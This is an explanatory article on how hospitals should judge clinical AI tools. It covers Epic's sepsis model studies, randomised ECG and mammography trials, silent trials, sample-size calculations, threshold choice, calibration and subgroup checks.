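A tool can get a high AUC from patients who are easy for anyone to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model, made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, ran silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston.

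The AUC was 0.89 under a widely used definition of sepsis. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. A physician on a ward should go by the AUC of 0.75, because her patients have been admitted and the model is worse at distinguishing who has sepsis in that group.

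Accuracy also differs between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, and its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the cut-off from a published study could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

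Readers should also check whether a study left out any patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and these made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, the share was 30%. The model had a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients there, so it warned of only about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model works when used as intended, but hospitals also have to treat the excluded patients.

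### Predictions that draw on the clinician's own suspicion

Leakage occurs when a model's development or test data contain information that would not exist yet at the moment its prediction is supposed to help. In hospital records, much of this information comes from what clinicians do. For example:

1. At 10:00, a physician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test.
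2. At 10:15, the model runs again, takes in the new antibiotic order and raises an alert.
3. At 14:00, the patient meets the study's definition of sepsis.

The study will record a warning almost four hours before the onset of sepsis, though the physician had acted 15 minutes before the alert.

Clinicians' actions can also leak into an evaluation through the reference standard. If a study counts patients as having sepsis only when somebody billed for treating it, a patient whose sepsis everybody missed counts as not having it. A model that misses the same patient gets credit for a true negative. To test for leakage, researchers can exclude every prediction made after a clinician's first relevant order and measure accuracy again.

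Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used antibiotics as a predictor. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, told the health news site Stat News that it was essentially "trying to predict what physicians are already doing" (Tech Brew, 2021).

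Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They used a clinical definition of sepsis and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis.

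Most of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics in time. The dispute centred on the 183 whom the model identified and clinicians had not treated promptly. A spokesperson for Epic told TechTarget that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that finding such patients was its purpose. The researchers considered 183 a small number, since it was only 7% of the patients with sepsis. By their figures, clinicians would have had to deal with about 38 alerted hospitalisations for each of these patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work an alert causes and whether it would have led to earlier treatment, and the study could not measure either.

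Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a cut-off low enough to flag many patients and had skipped the local tuning that hospitals need to do first. The objection about the cut-off is weak. A higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases than the 67% the tool already missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. The objection about tuning is fairer, but in making it Epic accepts, in effect, that a hospital can't rely on the advertised figure without doing more work.

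Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The researchers changed the definition, the timing and the patients at once, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in accuracy came from leakage.

Later studies of the first version mostly supported the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, patients with several illnesses and cancer patients. Becker's Hospital Review describes another evaluation, in which the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised and acted on it.

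On the other side, Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both kinds of result can be true, because a mediocre prediction may still help if it reaches someone who acts on it quickly.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied it in four health systems and found it more accurate than the first version in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Leakage also seems to be a much smaller problem, because the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

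Using the same definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because another measure of accuracy rose in the same analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed.

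The new model still produces many false alarms. At the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The definition of sepsis also affects a tool's reported performance. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three standard definitions and found an AUC of 0.94 for one based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 for the one most common in research and 0.85 for one that public health officials use to count cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. All three definitions rely at least partly on what clinicians record or order, and the research definition requires both cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated are not counted.

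In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, clinicians could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that counted as evidence of sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live.

How researchers count predictions can matter as much as the definition. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations. The model gives a new score every 15 minutes, but studies often keep only each patient's highest. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers did this. When they instead checked every hour whether the current score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

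They argue that the usual method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the last eight hours before onset, so it ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so they have less time to set off a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result of 0.62 is probably at the low end. This hospital group had not adjusted the model to its patients, and the other two teams got 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored individual predictions with their own methods.

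A hospital reading these studies first has to check which version of the model it uses. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, and the better results from 2026 do not apply to them.

### Whether patients fared better

A tool can pass all these tests and still fail to help patients, because physicians ignore it or would have found the same cases anyway. A randomised trial compares what happens with the tool and without it. Two large trials did this for ECG and mammography tools, and each tested the software together with the way clinicians used it.

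In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) randomised 120 American primary care teams. They assigned whole teams so that no clinician would treat some patients with the tool and others without it. The trial included 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG in routine care. Half the teams saw the AI result and could decide whether to order an echocardiogram.

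Within 90 days, clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction (here 50% or less) in 2.1% of patients whose teams had the tool and 1.6% of those whose teams did not, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Among patients with a positive AI result, the rates were 19.5% and 14.5%.

The clinicians' behaviour explains much of the size of this effect. Of the patients with a positive result, 49.6% had an echocardiogram when the team could see the result. When the team could not see it, 38.1% still had one, presumably because clinicians had other reasons to order it. About half of the flagged patients did not get the scan even with the tool, so the trial tested the AI result together with physicians who were free to disregard it. A clinic that scanned every flagged patient might find more weak hearts, but it would also do more scans.

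The trial does not give the tool's sensitivity, since most patients with negative results had no echocardiogram. The outcome it measured was diagnosis. Treatments exist for a heart that pumps weakly, so earlier diagnosis is likely to help, but the trial did not show that patients lived longer or felt better.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of using AI to organise breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers looked at each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them, if there were any.

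In the first results, from 2023, screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with no increase in false positives and almost half as much reading. Conti and colleagues note as a possible drawback that the AI group also had more in situ cancers (60 against 38), which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never cause harm. Finding one can lead to surgery the woman did not need.

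A better test is how many cancers appear between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed normal. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported this for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

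The sensitivity figures need careful reading, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The other 65 or so may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next round, or cancers that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show which.

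The MASAI trial is good evidence for a screening programme that wants to copy its whole procedure. It does not support letting AI read mammograms alone, because a radiologist read every one. It also does not separate the effect of the AI's risk score from the effect of the marks the AI placed on the images.

### Ranking the evidence

The following ranking runs from the evidence that can support the most trust to the evidence that can support the least.

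| Evidence | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| 1. A randomised trial that measured patients' health, with users and a pathway like the hospital's | Changing care in the way the trial did, including leaving out a step |
| 2. A randomised trial that measured diagnoses or missed cases, such as the ECG trial or MASAI | Using the tool in the same pathway to find disease, with the benefit to health still partly assumed |
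| 3. External validation on live patients, with a sound reference standard, some negative results checked, and only predictions made before clinicians acted | Believing the predictive values for similar patients and using them to decide who gets a confirmatory test |
| 4. External validation on old records | A provisional estimate, and a reason to test the tool locally |
| 5. Experiments in which clinicians use the tool on stored cases | Expectations about how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice |
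| 6. The developer's own test against expert labels | Further interest in the tool |
| 7. Clinicians' opinions of the tool | An expectation that they will be willing to use it |

Stored-case experiments can rank last on this list if they mainly collect opinions. Galiana-Bordera, Aquerreta-Escribano and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, had 46 clinicians assess cancer cases without AI and then, at least 30 days later, with it. This design is good for measuring whether AI improves their accuracy. However, the main results are survey answers (93% found the platform intuitive, for example), which provide little evidence about whether to believe a prediction.

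The ranking assumes that each study is well done and concerns the version the hospital would use. A careful validation of the current model is better evidence than a trial of a model the vendor has since replaced. The amount of evidence a hospital needs also depends on how it will use the result. If physicians order an echocardiogram after every positive ECG message and never skip one because of a negative message, good external validation is probably enough to start. If they want to use negative messages to cancel echocardiograms they would otherwise have ordered, they should ask for a trial of that use. The trial by Yao and colleagues did not test it.

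## Testing the tool on local patients before it is used

Published evidence shows how a tool performed on other hospitals' patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital therefore needs to measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients before any clinician acts on a result. The main way to do this is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients while staff hide its output from the clinicians treating them.

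### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, expect a model's performance to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, adds differences in coding and documentation habits, which matter most for tools that read the health record. If nurses on one ward record the breathing rate every hour and nurses on another record it once a shift, a sepsis tool will have fresher data on the first ward.

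Predictive values also change with how common the condition is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The invented ECG tool's positive messages are right 14.9% of the time at the first hospital. They would be right 5.4% of the time where 1% of patients have a weak heart pump, and 58.6% of the time in a heart clinic where 20% do. About 4% of negative messages would be wrong in that clinic, compared with 0.5% at the first hospital.

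Equipment can matter just as much. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial product on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines and 3 on Philips machines, and a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. When they flagged every mammogram with a score of 23 or more, sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. Only 35 women with cancer had Philips mammograms, so the Philips sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The difference in scores is much more certain because it comes from thousands of images.

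### Deciding what would be good enough

Before seeing how the tool performs, the hospital should write down which patients it is for, what a result will change, and how many errors of each kind the hospital will accept, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing figure. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the amount of validation to the scope of use and the clinical consequences, with no universal minimum.

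The hospital might write that the invented ECG tool will run on adults without known heart failure who have an ECG in routine care. A positive message will prompt the physician to consider an echocardiogram. After a negative message, she will still order any echocardiogram she would have ordered without the tool. The hospital will not use the tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if it flags more than 20% of patients, which is more than the ultrasound department could scan.

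### How many patients the test needs

Only patients who have the condition count towards sensitivity. To estimate it to within a chosen margin, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly this many of them:

Patients with the condition = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

To measure an expected sensitivity of 85% within a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital needs about 196 patients with a weak heart pump (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05²). If 3% of patients have the condition, the hospital has to test about 6,530 people to find that many.

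| Margin around a sensitivity of 85% | Weak hearts needed | Patients needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 49 | About 1,630 |
| 7 points | 100 | About 3,330 |
| 5 points | 196 | About 6,530 |
| 3 points | 544 | About 18,100 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. Specificity is much easier to measure because it is calculated from people without the condition, who make up nearly everyone tested. The same 6,530 people would be enough to estimate it to within about one percentage point.

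A test of this size may still not show whether the hypothetical tool meets the hospital's limit. If the tool's true sensitivity is 85%, the lower end of the confidence interval will fall below 80% about half the time. To have a four-in-five chance of keeping the lower end above 80%, the hospital would need to test about 15,700 patients, of whom about 470 would have weak hearts.

The calculation also assumes that every patient has an echocardiogram, which few hospitals could afford. Hospitals can instead scan all the patients the tool flags and a random sample of the rest, then correct for verification bias, but the margin of error will be wider.

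*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 22% of 131 studies of commercial eye-imaging tools included a sample size calculation.

### What a small hospital can do

A hospital that records 1,500 such ECGs a year will see about 45 weak hearts, so it would need more than four years to find 196. It also cannot simply rely on a large hospital's results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* warns that models from urban or specialist centres may not perform well in isolated rural ones.

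One way round this is an enriched sample, in which the hospital deliberately picks more patients with the condition than it would meet by chance. It could take 196 stored ECGs from patients whose echocardiograms showed a weak heart and 196 from patients whose echocardiograms did not. This gives sensitivity and specificity from 392 people. But half of this sample has the condition, so 85% of the invented tool's positive messages would be right. The hospital has to recalculate that figure for its real population:

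Positive predictive value = (0.85 × 0.03) / (0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.97) = 14.9%

The formula cannot correct for how the patients were chosen. Patients already diagnosed with a weak heart are often sicker than those who are undiagnosed, so the tool may detect their condition more easily. Testing on an enriched sample of old ECGs is therefore likely to overestimate the tool's sensitivity.

Small hospitals can also pool their patients if they use the same version of the tool. They should still look at each hospital's results separately, because the average can hide poor performance at one of them. If the tool's sensitivity is 90% at three hospitals and 70% at a fourth, the average is still 85%.

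The hospital could instead make a narrower claim and measure only how often a positive message is right. To estimate a predictive value of 14.9% to within 5 points, it would need about 195 positive messages, each checked with an echocardiogram. The invented tool would produce that many in about 1,140 patients, which is less than a year of ECGs. The hospital would learn nothing about missed cases, so it could not use negative messages to reassure anyone.

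Testing even 45 patients with weak hearts is enough to catch a gross failure. If the hypothetical tool's sensitivity is really 85%, it will miss 12 or more of them only about 3% of the time, so 12 or more misses would be a good reason to stop. But if its sensitivity had fallen to 75%, this check would fail to detect the drop about half the time.

### Stored cases first, then a silent trial

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, suggest that a hospital test a model on its historical data and then run it silently on current patients. Testing on historical data is quick because the outcomes are already known. If the model fails there, the hospital can probably skip the live test.

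The silent trial then tests the tool on the data it will receive in use. Because clinicians cannot see the tool's result, the result cannot cause verification bias. The people who read the echocardiograms should not see it either, or they may look harder for a weak heart in patients the tool flagged.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model predicts from ultrasound images whether a child has an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images that the developers had held back from training. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without showing its predictions to the clinicians. The AUC was then 0.50, no better than chance.

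Sensitivity in this trial was 100%, but only because the model flagged every kidney. Specificity was zero.

The team first suspected differences between the patient groups. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then found that the training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

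The researchers had found the fix by experimenting on the same images, so this figure may have overstated the model's performance. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC was 0.91. A hospital that changes a tool after a failed test should also test it again on new patients, because the old test is no longer independent evidence.

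### A silent trial on lung cancer slides

In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a model at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The model predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the gene EGFR, for which there are targeted drugs. Genetic sequencing can determine this but takes two to three weeks, so the hospital also runs a rapid test, which uses up some of the small biopsy and misses some mutations.

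The researchers wanted to know how many rapid tests the model could replace. They set two thresholds on its score:

1. Below the lower threshold, the hospital would treat the sample as negative and skip the rapid test.
2. Above the upper threshold, it would treat the sample as positive and skip the rapid test.
3. Between the two, it would do the rapid test as before.

Every positive sample would still need sequencing before treatment. The tool had to beat the rapid test's accuracy at the hospital, where 95.4% of the test's negative results and 98.8% of its positive results were correct.

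The researchers chose three pairs of thresholds using earlier cases. In those cases, the model's AUC was 0.896 for samples from the original tumour but only 0.760 for samples from places where the cancer had spread, so they limited the trial to samples from the original tumour. They then ran the model silently from May to August 2024 without changing the thresholds.

| | Strictest thresholds | Loosest thresholds |
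|---|---|---|
| Fewer rapid tests, expected from earlier cases | 25% | 43% |
| Fewer rapid tests in the silent trial | 18% | 43% |
| Negative results that were right in the trial | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Positive results that were right in the trial | 100% | 98.4% |

The AUC in the trial was 0.890, close to the earlier figure. Results took a median of 44 minutes from when the laboratory registered the sample, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test.

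This silent trial is well designed because the researchers fixed the thresholds first and compared the results with sequencing. Campanella and colleagues conclude that the new procedure is no worse than the rapid test alone. That seems likely, but the trial had only 197 samples, and with the loosest thresholds the share of correct negatives could be as low as 93%. The percentages describe the whole procedure, and even with the loosest thresholds, 57% of the answers came from the rapid test. The 96.3% figure is therefore not the accuracy of the model's own negatives.

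Another hospital could not safely copy the thresholds. The AUC was 0.772 on stored slides from Gothenburg, although there were only 95 of them. Scores for the same slides also differed somewhat between scanners, and with thresholds as extreme as 0.004 and 0.999, a small change in score could move a sample across one of them.

Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to run such trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the first review of its kind found huge variation in how researchers conduct them. Some used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) looked more widely at what happens after a model leaves its developers. Only 18 studies met its criteria, and the evidence from live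 use came mostly from radiology and from rich countries.

### Choosing the threshold

A tool can rank local patients well and still have the wrong threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London screening sites. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. In 2023, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, they raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

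The system's AUC had hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would not have noticed that it was recalling too many women. The recall rate showed this quickly, but it is not enough either. The researchers could not tell precisely how many cancers a stricter threshold would miss, because the whole deployment included 73 women with cancers found at screening, and the first two weeks included far fewer.

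A vendor's threshold can be even further off. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme in which the vendor's setting led to a recall rate of 48.3%, which local adjustment reduced to 13.0%.

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a method known as the Youden index. Blum and colleagues did this for each mammography machine and got thresholds of 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. These thresholds cut the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% without lowering overall sensitivity. But the researchers chose and tested them on the same women, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

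The Youden index also gives one point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity, which is a value judgment that is easy to miss. In 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have weak hearts, a point of sensitivity is 3 patients and a point of specificity is 97. The index therefore gives one missed case the same weight as 32 false alarms. In the Swiss data, where cancer was rarer, the ratio was about 173. These ratios may be reasonable, but the hospital should choose its own.

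It can do so by comparing what each threshold costs. Suppose the invented ECG tool's maker offers three settings:

| Setting of the invented tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged per 10,000 | Weak hearts found | Weak hearts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 92% | 1,001 | 225 | 75 |
| Standard | 85% | 85% | 1,710 | 255 | 45 |
| Sensitive | 92% | 72% | 2,992 | 276 | 24 |

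If every flagged patient has an echocardiogram, moving from the strict setting to the standard one takes 709 more scans and finds 30 more weak hearts, or about 24 scans for each. Moving from standard to sensitive takes another 1,282 scans and finds another 21 weak hearts, or about 61 scans for each. Whether that is worthwhile is the hospital's decision, but this hospital has already ruled out flagging more than 20% of patients, so it can't use the sensitive setting.

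### Testing probability calibration

If the tool shows clinicians a probability, the hospital also has to test whether it matches how often the outcome occurs in local patients. According to *From bedside to bench*, a review of predictive AI, models that do well on their developers' patients are often less well calibrated elsewhere.

Suppose the hospital can see the predicted probability behind each of the hypothetical ECG tool's messages during the test. Staff sort 10,000 patients into groups by that probability and count the patients with weak hearts in each group. The first group contains the patients for whom the tool gave a negative message.

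| Average predicted risk | Patients | Weak hearts predicted | Weak hearts found | Observed risk | Risk after correcting the intercept | Risk after correcting intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,290 | 41 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 71 | 7.1% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| 25% | 440 | 110 | 72 | 16.4% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 270 | 162 | 112 | 41.5% | 48.7% | 41.2% |

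The invented tool predicted 413 weak hearts, and the echocardiograms showed 300. To correct its probabilities, a statistician converts each one into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and applies a straight line:

Corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × original log-odds

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would leave the predictions unchanged. The simplest correction keeps the slope at 1 and changes the intercept, here to −0.46, so that the predicted risks add up to the correct total of 300. However, the corrected risks are too low for the first group and too high for the last.

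That pattern means the predictions are too extreme, so the correction needs a slope below 1. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such a line, gives an intercept of −0.70 and a slope of 0.85. For a patient with a predicted risk of 60%, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.405. The corrected log-odds are −0.70 + 0.85 × 0.405 = −0.355, or a risk of 41%.

The hospital should check the new formula on later patients, because it will fit the old ones partly by luck. Recalibration also cannot fix a tool that ranks patients badly, because it doesn't change their order. If the Toronto team had recalibrated their model when its AUC was 0.50, it would have given every child roughly the average risk. Those predictions would have matched the observed frequency but would not have helped physicians tell which children were at higher risk.

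Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared three ways for a hospital to adopt a ready-made model: using it as it is, changing its threshold with local data, or retraining part of it on local patients. They studied COVID-19 diagnosis in four groups of English hospitals. Retraining can change how the model ranks patients, which a new threshold cannot, so it could in principle fix more. However, it produces a different model that needs its own test.

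### Checking subgroups and deciding

A tool can perform acceptably on average but fail for one group of patients. Before the test, the hospital should list the groups it will check, such as women, older patients and patients examined on each type of machine, and count how many people with the condition each group contains.

In their second silent trial, Kwong and colleagues reported a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup with obstructed kidneys, and took this as support for the model's safety. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but that was based on six examinations of obstructed kidneys and is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 54%. For children with swelling on both sides, the 100% came from a single examination. Many children also had several ultrasounds, so all 75 examinations of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 patients. The hospital found no sign of a problem in these groups,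 but it has not ruled one out.

Staff should also examine the errors one by one. Campanella and colleagues found that their model missed mutations in some samples that contained mostly blood and little tumour. A hospital could exclude such samples without knowing anything else about how the model works.

The hospital then compares the results with the limits it wrote down at the start.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
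|---|---|---|
| Adopt | The results meet the limits, allowing for chance | The invented ECG tool flags 167 of 196 weak hearts (95% confidence interval 80% to 90%) and fewer than 20% of patients |
| Adjust, then test again | The tool ranks patients well, but the threshold, probabilities or data feed are wrong | The London mammography threshold; the Toronto image files |
| Restrict | The tool works for a group the hospital can recognise in advance | Lung samples from the original tumour only |
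| Reject | No setting meets the limits, or nobody can explain a serious failure | The invented ECG tool flags only 130 of 196 weak hearts and already fills the ultrasound department |

Use of the tool can be restricted to certain machines as well as certain patients. The software in the Swiss study had a sensitivity of only 77.1% on Philips mammograms, even with a separate threshold for them, and Blum and colleagues suggest withdrawing AI from some devices altogether.

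If the invented tool flagged 150 of the 196, its sensitivity would be 76.5%, with an interval from about 71% to 82%. The hospital could not tell whether the tool met the 80% limit, so it would have to test more patients or reject the tool for now. It should not lower the limit to 75% just so the tool passes.

### What a silent trial cannot show

The biggest limitation of a silent trial is that it cannot show how clinicians would react to the AI's results, because they never see them. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, hiding the output eliminated the risk of automation bias but also made that bias impossible to measure.

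The difference can be large. In the American ECG trial by Yao and colleagues, only about half of the patients whose clinicians could see a positive result had an echocardiogram. If clinicians at the hospital scan a random half of the patients whom the invented tool flags, they will find about 128 of the 300 weak hearts, or 43%, although the tool's sensitivity in the silent trial was 85%. Clinicians would probably choose better than at random, but a silent trial cannot show how much better.

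For the same reason, *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, silent deployment cannot directly show that a tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. In the New York trial, every patient still had the rapid test, so the saving of up to 43% is a calculation that assumes pathologists would trust the model enough to cancel the test.

A silent trial also cannot show that patients do better with the tool. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that technical measures often fail to predict a tool's clinical impact. A successful silent trial is therefore a reason to let some clinicians see the results under observation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using that stage to study automation bias and how often clinicians override the tool.

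### Repeating the test

A tool that passes a local test can still become unreliable later. In the British mammography programme, the recall rate roughly tripled again after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the software.

Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to repeat local validation at intervals for as long as they use a model. They argue that researchers often choose the data for an external validation because it is available, and that success on a few datasets does not show that a model is reliable everywhere. Some models also depend on how a hospital runs. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

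The obvious objection to local testing is its cost. *AI as an intervention* describes prospective validation as expensive, especially when it involves randomised trials. A full test of the hypothetical ECG tool takes about 6,530 echocardiograms, and a hospital with a dozen tools could not do that for each one every year. Small hospitals would pay the most per patient treated and get the least precise results.

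This objection applies strongly to repeating the full test on a fixed schedule, but much less to smaller tests. A hospital could check 195 positive messages each year and repeat the larger test only when the tool, the ECG machines or the patients change substantially. Neighbouring hospitals that use the same version of the tool could share the work.

The resources that local testing requires are another reason to keep external validation, which Youssef and colleagues propose replacing with local tests. A good external study saves hundreds of hospitals from each having to discover that a tool is poor. For a hospital that sees 45 patients with weak hearts a year, it will also estimate the tool's performance more precisely than the hospital could alone. The local test can then show whether the tool's performance at that hospital differs seriously from the estimate.

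## Weighing the result for a single patient

A hospital that has tested the invented ECG tool knows how often it is right in groups of patients, but a physician has to decide about one patient at a time. Suppose a physician sees a 58-year-old man who feels well and had his ECG at a routine check. About 3% of people like him have a weak heart pump. She also sees a 72-year-old woman who is breathless with swollen ankles, but who has a chronic lung disease that could explain the breathlessness. The physician puts the woman's chance of a weak heart pump at 30%. If the tool gives a positive message for both patients, the message means something different for each, because the woman was more likely to have a weak heart pump before the test.

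### Whether the patient and the recording fit

The physician should first ask whether anyone has tested the tool on similar patients and recordings. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF*, a copy of the FDA's summary of one tool, limits that tool to 12-lead ECGs recorded at rest, so a smartwatch tracing is outside its scope. The developer trained it on 930,689 ECGs, 97% of them from White patients. The patients in the accuracy study were more varied, but only 2% of the roughly 15,000 were Asian, about 300 people, and few of them will have had a weak heart.

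Some checks are more mundane. The ECG has to belong to this patient, be recent and have its electrodes in the right places.

Software can do part of this work by looking for unusual inputs, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. Some detectors flag an input when the model gives no answer a high probability. The model also turns each recording into a long list of numbers, and other detectors flag a recording whose numbers are far from those of the training cases. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray tool that uses both kinds to catch mistaken inputs, such as an X-ray of a limb.

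Gross mismatches like this may be fairly easy to catch. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues this for separating retinal photographs from other images, and warns that a tool without such screening will still give a probability for the wrong kind of image. But good results on standard test sets don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested existing detectors on a chest X-ray model and found that most of their benchmark performance did not carry over.

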